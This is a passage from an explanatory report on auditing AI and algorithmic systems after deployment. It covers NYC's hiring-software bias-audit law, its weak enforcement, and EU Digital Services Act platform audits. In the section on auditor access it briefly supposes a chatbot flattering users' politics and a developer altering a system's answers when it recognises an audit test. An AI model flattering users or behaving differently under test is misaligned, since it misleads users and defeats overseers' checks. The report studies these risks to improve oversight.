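# Auditing AI systems after deployment: who does it, how it enforces the law, and how regulators build the capacity

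## What a post-deployment audit is and who can carry one out

In a post-deployment audit, someone who did not build an AI system examines it against a stated criterion when it is already in use. Such systems rank job applicants, screen tenants, choose who sees a housing advertisement, set prices and flag welfare claims for investigation. The practice borrows from accountancy, where an auditor checks a company's books against accounting rules, and from social science. Government economists developed the original "audit studies" to detect racial discrimination in housing (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024, *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*).

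### The parts of an audit

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability. They collected 341 academic studies that met this definition and excluded papers that measured fairness without a particular system to assess or anyone to hold accountable. In practice, the definition has four parts: a criterion, evidence, a conclusion and a consequence.

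*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses the example of a CV-screening tool that sorts applicants by type of job, gives each a score between 0 and 1, and recommends those above a cut-off. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and the tool recommends 200 of the men and 130 of the women. An auditor calculates the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Here, the women's rate of 13% divided by the men's rate of 20% gives 0.65. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. In this audit, the rule is the criterion, the applicants' records are the evidence, and the conclusion is that the tool falls short. The consequence might be an order to fix the tool or an employer's decision to drop it.

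Without the criterion, the vendor and a rejected applicant have no shared standard for judging whether a ratio of 0.65 is acceptable. If the employer never recorded applicants' sex, the evidence needed to calculate the ratio is missing. If the auditor only provides a table of selection rates, readers have to guess whether the tool passed. And if the report has no consequences, the employer can ignore it.

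A vague criterion may do more harm than none, because meeting it makes a system look credible. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, studied software that American forensic laboratories use to judge how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. Each laboratory must test the software before using it in casework, following a 2020 standard. (Laboratories run these tests themselves, before deployment, but the lesson also applies to later audits.) The researchers read five of the resulting reports and found that all five could pass as compliant, although none set limits on the software's use wherever it failed, as the standard's drafters had wanted. The standard required laboratories to "address" and "consider" various matters without specifying how much testing that took. Such limits matter in court. In two federal cases, judges excluded the software's output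 because the sample fell outside the range that the laboratory had validated. Judges can't apply that test if the laboratory hasn't set a range.

### How it differs from testing, certification and monitoring

Testing before release can only predict how a system will behave once people use it. The prediction can fail because those people differ from the ones the system learned from. For example, a CV-screening tool trained on applicants for office jobs may do badly with applicants for warehouse work. It can also fail because the developer changes the product. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model and its surrounding software and users change their habits.

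The decisions people make when using a tool also affect the outcome, and a test of the software alone would miss them. A recruiter who raises the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.9 changes who gets an interview without altering the software. With the DNA programs, the analyst has to enter an estimate of how many people contributed to the sample, and Jin and colleagues report that this choice significantly affects the result.

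Certification gives a product a mark, usually before sale, based on evidence that it meets a standard. Manufacturers can often declare that their own products qualify for the EU's CE mark, but riskier products need a review by a "notified body", an accredited outside assessor. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes a similar role for notified bodies in checking some high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act. Unlike certification, a check by a market surveillance authority is a post-deployment audit. These national bodies check products already on sale and can order a company to correct or withdraw them.

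A company may monitor the right system at the right time and still change little. Cen and Alur recall that around 2017 Facebook's news feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists did not find until 2019 that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public heard of it only in 2021, from a whistleblower. Researchers disagree about whether employees can count as auditors. Birhane and colleagues accept them if they work separately from the engineers who built the system, whereas Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit departments too close to the company to give credible assurance on their own.

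### Who audits

The research literature has no settled names for auditors. Birhane and colleagues call a consultancy that a company hires to examine its product an "internal" auditor, Cen and Alur call it "external", and Hartmann and colleagues call it a "second party". Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, note that by convention it may even be called a "third party". These labels are less useful than knowing who chose the auditor, who pays it, and what it can see.

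| Auditor | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor can usually see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted auditor | Usually the audited company | Usually the audited company | Whatever the contract allows |
| Reviewer named under a settlement | The parties, on terms in the settlement | Usually the audited company | The data and reports that the settlement obliges the company to provide |
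| Outside auditor | Nobody; the auditor picks the target | Foundations, donors, universities or newsrooms | The system's public behaviour, plus leaked, donated or published records |
| State audit office | The law that sets up the office | The public budget | Files, data and staff of the government bodies under audit |
| In-house team | The regulator or public body that employs the team | The public budget | Whatever the employer's legal powers reach |

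Contracted auditors can see a great deal, but the company may decide what they look at and what the public learns. HireVue, which makes hiring software, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, controlled its scope, and made anyone who wanted to read the results sign a non-disclosure agreement. Pymetrics, another maker of hiring software, helped frame the questions for what its auditors called a "cooperative audit". Raji and colleagues regard both arrangements as compromising.

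A settlement can take away some of that control, because the company has agreed in writing to what the reviewer will check. The consulting firm Guidehouse is the reviewer under the US Department of Justice's settlement with Facebook over bias in its advertising.

Unlike contracted auditors, outside auditors choose their own questions, but they must often rely on publicly available information, and companies sometimes try to stop them. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist demand to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivers ads, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. Some companies have resorted to criminal charges under anti-hacking laws, according to *Radical Proposal* (2021), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

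Public bodies can compel answers that outside auditors can only request, but they may lack the staff to carry out audits. Raji and colleagues judged in 2022 that American regulators lacked the capacity for such audits, and a bill then before Congress proposed 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. Public bodies may also lack independence. Hartmann and colleagues doubt that a state regulator is genuinely independent when it examines the state's own systems. This is a good reason to have state audit offices, which are separate from the departments they examine.

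### What independence means

An auditor is independent when its judgement does not depend on the goodwill of the party it audits. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) ranks audit arrangements by independence. Self-review ranks lowest, followed by review by a second team under the same managers, then review by a separate organisation that the audited company pays. An auditor ranks highest if someone other than the audited company appoints and pays it and it has enforceable rights of access. The audited company pays for most third-party audits of algorithms today.

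The evidence that payment affects audits comes from other industries and is fairly strong. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when their fees came from a common pool than when the audited firm paid them. The trial also changed how auditors got their assignments, so payment may not explain all of the improvement. Hopes of further business also make inspectors more lenient. Private garages were more likely to pass cars that failed emissions standards when they had more chances to sell the owner other services.

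In an analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. This is a reason to make companies change auditors regularly, but each new auditor has to learn how the firm works. For a large advertising platform, just understanding the data could take months.

Audit capture occurs when auditors depend so much on the companies they audit that their judgement is no longer independent. It can happen even when the company does not pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI developers mostly submit to outside evaluation voluntarily, so an evaluator who wants access to the next model has a reason to be lenient about the current one. An auditor with a legal right of access does not have that incentive, whoever pays for the audit.

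### What access allows an auditor to conclude

With black-box access, an auditor can give a system inputs and see its outputs, but can't see its code, data or internal workings. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car without being able to inspect the parts. For the CV tool, the auditor might submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name. If the scores differ consistently, the auditor has shown that the name affects the result. Matching scores are much weaker evidence that the name has no effect. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains that black-box tests can reveal a failure, but no finite number of queries can rule one out without further assumptions. Invented CVs also can't show how many real women an employer turned down.

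That requires data on actual applicants and decisions. Design notes and internal test results can also show what a company knew and when, which matters wherever the law depends on intent. An auditor cannot tell what the finished tool does from training data alone (the examples from which a model learned), because the same data can produce models that behave quite differently. A genuine record can also be incomplete. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* gives the sensible rule that a record which breaks off early is evidence only about the part it covers.

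An auditor with access to the code and the model itself can trace a fault to one component, or use the model's internal calculations to search for inputs that make it fail. The auditor can also gather evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' politics. If nobody can tell from the model's internal state whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence against flattery than a large number of harmless conversations. An auditor could look for traces of an applicant's sex inside the CV tool in the same way, but would still need other evidence to learn what recruiters do with the scores.

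Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs. Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum and think that full access is often unnecessary. Black-box tests protect trade secrets, cost less, and work on many products without redesign. Casper and colleagues argue that any rigorous audit needs more. They differ most sharply over whether black-box results can be trusted. Cen and Alur write that these results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that a developer who knows the test can alter the answers. Casper and colleagues have the better argument here, because the guarantee holds only if the auditor tests the same system that the public uses.

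Recent experiments suggest that what an auditor needs depends on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits of small classifiers, which are models that sort cases into two categories. More data and computing power improved estimates of the gap between groups more than deeper access to the model did. But deeper access was decisive when the auditor had to detect that a developer had replaced the model's response with its response to a different input.

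### How a finding changes conduct

Few auditors can change a system themselves, so their findings have to reach someone who can. Regulators can impose fines and order changes. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) cites the UK data protection regulator's fine against TikTok for improper use of children's data. Maximum penalties range from $1,500 per violation under New York City's hiring law to 6% of worldwide annual turnover under the EU's Digital Services Act. Courts can award damages or order a company to stop, and the threat of a judgment often leads to a settlement. Legal pressure can also work on governments. Birhane and colleagues credit the British legal non-profit Foxglove with halting an algorithm that the Home Office used to sort visa applications. Publicity can work without any legal power. Microsoft, for example, discontinued a dataset of celebrities' faces after an investigation by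 the *Financial Times*. A company can also lose business if customers leave, or if a government or insurer makes a satisfactory audit a condition of the contract.

Birhane and colleagues found that only some audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted, and that the effects of academic audits were often unclear. A company can also use a good result to deflect criticism. The facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised itself as "100% accurate across all demographic groups", citing a test method from the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group. The claim did not address the legal actions over how the company had obtained its images of people's faces.

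## New York City's law on auditing hiring software

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial decision-making software. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) forbids employers from using certain hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them within the past year. Contracted auditors do most of the work. Because employers must publish the results, researchers have been able to study the audits. The state's audit office has since examined how well the city enforces the law.

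The City Council passed the law in November 2021 but left many details to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces it. DCWP held two rounds of public comment on its rules, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023 after two delays.

### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a "simplified output" about a person, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. It covers tools that only do the initial screening of CVs, even if a person makes the final choice. It doesn't cover spreadsheets, spam filters or software that looks for promising people who haven't applied. For the law to apply, the job must be based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one.

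The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, this happens when an employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

Two employers can use the same CV-scoring tool and only one of them need an audit. An employer that bases half of its decision on the tool's score, 30% on an interview and 20% on a written test needs one, because the score counts for more than any other factor. If the employer instead gives the interview 40%, the score 35% and the test 25%, it doesn't need an audit, although the score may still decide who gets the job. Each employer determines for itself whether it needs an audit, and the law doesn't require it to register the tool or explain its reasoning to DCWP.

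### How the auditor calculates the ratios

The auditor calculates one of two rates for each group, depending on whether the tool selects applicants or scores them, and then compares the groups:

- **Selection rate** = people in the group who move forward ÷ people in the group who applied
- **Scoring rate** = people in the group who score above the median for all applicants ÷ people in the group who received a score
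- **Impact ratio** = the group's rate ÷ the rate of the group with the highest rate

The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. An invented example in DCWP's rules shows why the combination matters. A CV-screening tool advances 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the women's impact ratio is 0.98. The lowest ratio for any racial group is 0.84. But only 7 of 17 Native American and Alaska Native women (41.2%) advance, compared with 52.2% of white men, which gives those women a ratio of 0.79.

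Those 17 women make up less than 1% of the applicants, and the rules let an auditor leave out the impact ratio of any group below 2%. So the auditor could omit the only ratio in the example that falls under 0.8. The auditor would still have to justify the omission and report the group's size and selection rate, and a reader could calculate the ratio from the published figures.

The 0.8 figure is the threshold of the four-fifths rule. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces many workplace civil rights laws, generally treats a lower ratio as evidence of "adverse impact". But the ratio alone does not establish whether there was illegal discrimination, whether it is above or below 0.8.

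Local Law 144 uses the federal calculation but not the federal threshold, and it sets no minimum ratio of its own. It does not require the auditor to reach a conclusion or the employer to act on a bad result. In another of DCWP's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men. The impact ratio is 0.33, though the groups are very small. An employer with this result could publish it and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it might well be breaking other laws against discrimination.

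The scoring rate can miss disparities among the top scorers. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 15 of them are men, women reach the interview at a third of the men's rate, and the audit doesn't show it. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, criticise the use of the median because employers set their own cut-offs. They recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores.

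### Who audits, and with what data

To count as independent, an auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and during the audit it can't work for the employer or vendor or hold a financial interest in either. It can accept an ordinary fee, so the rules don't remove the incentive to please a paying client. DCWP does not approve auditors. A vendor can commission an audit and share it with its customers, but each employer remains responsible for making sure a valid audit exists.

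The auditor must normally use records of real applicants. These may come from several employers, and an employer can rely on the resulting audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use "test data" instead. DCWP has set no standard for statistical significance, and its only requirement for test data is an explanation of where the data came from. Cen and Alur point out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool and how to interpret what they find.

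Pooling employers' records can hide discrimination, because the employers may have hired for different kinds of jobs. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for office jobs, but 30 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women for warehouse jobs. In each job, one sex advances at half the rate of the other. When the auditor combines the records, 90 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women advance, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

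### Publication, notice and penalties

Before using a tool, the employer must post a summary of the latest audit in the jobs section of its website. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, rate and impact ratio for each group. It also lists the number of applicants the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must add the date it began using the tool, and keep everything online for six months after it last uses the tool.

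At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the employer's website is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example for a candidate with a disability. The law firm briefing *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (DLA Piper, 2026) describes this as a right to "opt out", which overstates what candidates get.

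The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses a tool without a valid audit is a separate violation, and so is failing to give a required notice. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for 365 days.

These penalties apply to employers that skip the audit, the summary or the notice. DCWP passes complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. A rejected candidate can't sue under Local Law 144 but keeps any right to sue under other laws.

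### When an applicant's sex or race is unknown

Many applicants choose not to state their sex or race, and some employers never ask. The auditor counts these people but leaves them out of the ratios. In this invented example, the auditor sees only the first row:

| Applicants | Men who advance | Women who advance | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex known to the auditor | 200 of 400 (50%) | 176 of 400 (44%) | 0.88 |
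| Sex unknown to the auditor | 60 of 100 (60%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.33 |
| Everyone | 260 of 500 (52%) | 196 of 500 (39.2%) | 0.75 |

The published summary would give a ratio of 0.88 and mention 200 applicants of unknown sex, but the true ratio is about 0.75, which is below four-fifths. An auditor can't guess those applicants' sex from their names, because DCWP does not allow inferred data. This rule avoids errors from bad guesses but leaves the reader with no estimate.

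Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far the missing applicants could move each published ratio. If *x* applicants did not state their sex, the lowest possible rate for women assumes that all *x* were women and none advanced. The highest assumes that all *x* were women and every one of them advanced:

selected ÷ (applied + *x*) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + *x*) ÷ (applied + *x*)

In the example, *x* is 200, so the women's selection rate lies between 176/600 (29%) and 376/600 (63%). Dividing by the men's known rate of 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.59 and 1.25. When the researchers did the same for the real audits that reported how much data was missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8.

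As they acknowledge, that figure rests on the unlikely assumption that all the missing applicants come from one group. If these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share of ratios that could fall below 0.8 would drop to 28%. Even so, a published ratio above 0.8 is weak evidence that a tool treats applicants equally when many of them are missing from the calculation. In several audits, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest.

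### What researchers found when they looked for the audits

Wright and colleagues tested the law from a job seeker's point of view. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for an audit report and a notice to candidates, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings. They also emailed the employers and found two more reports that way.

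In all, 18 employers had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (5%) had a report and 12 (4%) had a notice. Only 11 employers had both. The sample leaned towards large employers that hire graduates, and the researchers drew it from a list that included some employers they already knew had posted audits. So the rate among all employers in the city could be lower.

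Even the students, who had an hour's training, usually failed to find the documents after clicking through 17 to 19 pages on average. Some employers put them in a page footer and others among privacy notices and diversity statements. None of the reports explained its figures well enough to help a candidate decide whether to apply. A candidate who understood the figures would still have nothing to compare them with, because employers don't have to publish figures on bias among their human recruiters.

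Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, searched for longer, spending hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The gap suggests that the audits cover a small part of the market, but it doesn't measure lawbreaking, because much of that software may fall outside the law and not every company hires in New York.

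The contents of the audits were often poor:

- Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants and 16% used test data. For the remaining 9%, the researchers couldn't tell. One audit that used test data generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so its results could reveal nothing about the tool.
- In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1. That is impossible under the city's formula, which divides by the highest rate. Auditors had disagreed about which groups to include when choosing the highest.
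- In 86% of audits, the researchers couldn't find the date on which the employer began using the tool, although the law requires it. In 62%, they couldn't tell which jobs the tool was for.
- Of the 25 reports from 2023, only 13 had a successor in 2024 that the researchers could find. Some employers or auditors had posted the new audit at the old web address and erased the earlier one.

Several employers also published partly identical results. Reports on HireVue's tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to draw on the same analysis. This may be because the audits pooled data from several employers, which the rules allow. But someone applying to JetBlue could not tell from its report how the tool had treated JetBlue's own applicants.

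The two studies measured how often tools fall below four-fifths in different ways. Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios and found only nine of 386 below 0.8, whereas Gerchick and colleagues counted audits and found at least one such ratio in 53% of them. An audit contains many ratios, so a few low ones can affect a large share of audits. Gerchick and colleagues also had a later and larger collection. All the low ratios in their data came from comparisons by race, either alone or combined with sex.

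Some companies nevertheless presented their audits as showing that their tools were unbiased. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version apparently did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even where data on most applicants' sex or race was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

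### Why a missing audit proves so little

When an employer has posted no audit, an outsider can't tell whether it has broken the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". There are several possible explanations, and only some are violations. The employer may not use an automated hiring tool, may never have heard of the law, may consider its tool out of scope, or may be waiting for an auditor. It may also have posted the report somewhere obscure, or paid for an audit and not published it.

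Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Each of those answers may be correct, but to check one, an investigator would need to know how the employer's recruiters weigh the tool's score against everything else, and only the company has that information. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool.

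Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. Publishing an impact ratio of 0.6 could prompt an EEOC investigation or help a plaintiff in a lawsuit over hiring software. An employer's lawyers may reasonably decide that a possible city fine is the smaller risk. The published audits would then come mostly from employers with good results, and would make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

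Auditors' accounts support this suspicion. In a companion study, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed people in the audit trade. Wright and colleagues report that several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to post the audit. Interviewees also believed that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule. These impressions deserve some weight because the interviewees see unpublished results, but outsiders cannot check them. Wright and colleagues also describe one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas. The employer did not reply when they asked about the report, and it may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

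Auditors told Groves and colleagues that they struggled to get the data they needed, partly because the law places its duties on employers, while the vendor usually holds the model and its data. Auditors also worried that the law was open enough to interpretation that a dishonest company could choose favourable data. Groves and colleagues attributed some of this openness to industry lobbying, which shaped the definition of a covered tool when the rules were drafted.

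Wright and colleagues propose defining a covered tool by its purpose. Any software that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking would need an audit, however much weight the employer claims to give the result. In the earlier example, both employers would have to comply, and an investigator would only have to show that they used the tool. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the regulator before using a tool, which would also make missing audits much easier to spot. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), Illinois's Human Rights Act has instead prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, so a discriminatory result can itself break the law.

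### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

DCWP has mostly waited for complaints, which is a weak way to enforce this law because violations are hard for candidates to see. Very few people have complained. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office also audits governments' own use of AI, published an audit judging DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective".

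The Comptroller's staff first tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's general line for information and complaints, and posing as members of the public with concerns about hiring software. DLA Piper reports that 75% of these calls were misrouted and never reached DCWP. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.) The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers obey the law.

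The Comptroller's staff then repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies whose audits appeared in the Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union collections. DCWP had found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. DCWP had not followed its own written procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help.

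The 17 are possible violations that no tribunal has tested. But the review probably understates the problem in one respect, because all 32 companies had published an audit and so had at least tried to comply. It included no employers that had failed to publish one, and the most serious violations would be among those.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, consult the technology office, and check that employers renew their audits every year. It also agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where needed. These could show how much weight an employer gives to a score, which is not in any published document.

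DCWP refused to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all 17 possible violations. DCWP's first claim is hard to reconcile with these refusals, since an agency that does not look for violations will have little evidence of them. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that DCWP may do so and rarely does. The Comptroller's reading fits the text better, because nothing in the law makes enforcement depend on a complaint.

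### What the law has achieved

Local Law 144 has produced new public information. Gerchick and colleagues combined the 116 audits into a dataset that anyone can download, with results by sex and race for tools from 22 vendors. Most of what researchers know about the weaknesses of these audits comes from documents that companies would otherwise have kept private.

The law has also helped to create an audit trade. The 116 audits came from 11 auditing organisations, and some practitioners have used the work to develop better methods. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out criteria for judging whether a system meets the law's requirements, and argues that purely mathematical tests of bias are not enough. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, of the audit firm Eticas, describe their software for automating the required tests and the problems they met in *What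 we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025). These firms profit from the law but have also been among its more informed critics.

Some employers have responded by giving up the tools. One told Wright and colleagues that it uses such software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. The researchers think the law's best chance of changing the industry is to make employers ask what their software does and whether they need it. The evidence for this is thin, since it consists of a few employers' own statements. If the recruiters who replace a tool are more biased than the tool was, candidates end up worse off.

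It is unclear whether the city had fined anyone under the law by late 2026. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in June 2025. Timko and Schmidt's summary of the Comptroller's audit describes enforcement actions as rare and mentions no fine.

DCWP has become more assertive since the Comptroller's audit. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and in autumn 2026 he made enforcing existing laws central to the city's approach to AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The agency also has more money and staff, including a new Research and Analytics Division. In a November 2026 client alert, *Don't Try This in New York City*, the law firm WilmerHale advised companies to list their automated hiring tools before DCWP contacts them. Under *Local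 Law 25 of 2026*, the city has also ordered a study and public report on how such tools affect employees.

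## Yearly audits of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires an independent auditor to examine each of the largest online services in the EU every year and conclude whether it meets each of its legal obligations. Under New York City's law, by contrast, an auditor can publish impact ratios without deciding whether a tool passed. The DSA audits cover much more than AI, but they include the recommender systems that choose what each user sees, automated moderation, and ad targeting.

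The requirement applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, TikTok, Zalando and Wikipedia. In 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, added Roblox, Reddit and ChatGPT, classing ChatGPT as a search engine. According to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*, the three have until the end of December 2026 to comply with the extra duties, so ChatGPT has not yet had its first audit.

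### What Article 37 requires

Article 37 of the DSA and a more detailed "delegated regulation", which the Commission adopted in October 2023, set the rules for these audits (Zornetta, 2026, *Beyond Self-Reporting*). The platform chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. The auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months or sell it any in the following 12, and can't audit it for more than ten years in a row. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, though an ordinary fee from the audited company is acceptable, as in New York.

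The auditor gets far more than black-box access. The platform must give the auditor access to its data, documents, computer systems, testing environments, premises and staff, and can't interfere with the choice of samples. The audit covers all the platform's duties under the DSA, plus any voluntary codes it has signed. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations in the first year, though many don't apply to every service. The obligations range from simple ones, such as publishing a contact address, to very broad ones, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks" to elections, public health or children.

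For each obligation, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

- **Positive:** the platform complied.
- **Positive with comments:** the platform complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or recommends minor improvements.
- **Negative:** the platform did not comply.

Auditors must reach each conclusion with "reasonable assurance", which the regulation defines as a high but not absolute level of certainty. An auditor who can't reach a conclusion must explain why. The separate conclusions determine the overall audit opinion, which is negative if any one of them is negative.

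A platform that receives anything less than a fully positive opinion has one month to answer the auditor's recommendations in an "audit implementation report". It may reject a recommendation, but must explain why and show how it will comply by other means. It must publish the audit within three months of receiving it, with sensitive details removed if necessary. The findings can be months old by then. X's second audit, for example, covered the period up to 30 June 2025 and became public in late November.

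The delegated regulation does not define most of the standards platforms must meet. Auditors use benchmarks that the platforms provide, which a critic quoted by Zornetta calls an "answer key against which auditors will grade their homework". Large audit firms had warned the Commission that results would be hard to compare without common criteria.

Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, accepted this arrangement almost completely when it audited Facebook. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. EY mostly copied the text of the law as its audit criteria and added Meta's definitions of the vague terms. For instance, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post plainly illegal content. Meta defined this as seven violations in a year, after which it blocks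 the user's access in the relevant country for 24 hours. Holznagel found no case in which EY told Meta that its definition was wrong. The audit did at least make the definitions public, so regulators and critics can now challenge them.

### How the audit firms gather evidence

Most of the firms follow ISAE 3000, an international standard for examining things other than past financial accounts. It takes five techniques from financial auditing:

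- **Inspection:** examining records, settings or samples of code. EY compared YouTube's code and documentation with its public explanation of how it recommends videos.
- **Observation:** watching someone carry out a procedure, such as a moderator handling a complaint.
- **Inquiry:** questioning managers and other people who know the system.
- **Confirmation:** asking a third party to corroborate a fact.
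- **Re-performance:** repeating a procedure independently to see whether it works as documented.

These techniques suit a finance department. If a company's rule requiring two signatures on large payments works in March, it will probably still work in September unless someone changes it. But a recommender system keeps learning from new data, the platform runs experiments on some of its users, and no two users see the same feed. A setting that works on the auditor's account in March may do little for another user in September.

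KPMG, which audited TikTok, acknowledged this problem. It could not determine whether users' choices had properly altered their recommendations throughout the year, because it lacked evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to the system. EY checked that Facebook and Instagram users could easily find the setting for choosing how the platform recommends content. Campaigners had complained that the option to turn off profiling did not stay on, which this check would not reveal. According to Holznagel, EY did not mention this as a problem.

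The firms also limit their assurances. In its YouTube audit, EY declined to give "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording for TikTok and LinkedIn. EY said this was because algorithms may not work consistently or as intended. Holznagel replies that this is a reason to test them. The delegated regulation partly supports the firms, since it requires tests only when the auditor still has "reasonable doubts" after other checks. But researchers, journalists and whistleblowers have published so much about the harms of recommender systems that an auditor would struggle to rule out such doubts.

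### Different tests for the same rule

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on three rules about algorithms. They found that the auditors had checked quite different things:

| Rule | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options were available and easy to reach | Could not determine that the options had worked all year |
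| No advertisements based on profiling for users known to be minors | Reported that YouTube sorts minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, so left age checks unexamined |
| No targeting of advertisements by health, politics or other sensitive data | Checked that advertisers can't select such categories | Noted that contracts make advertisers responsible for the data they use | Tested that TikTok blocks advertisements containing banned keywords |

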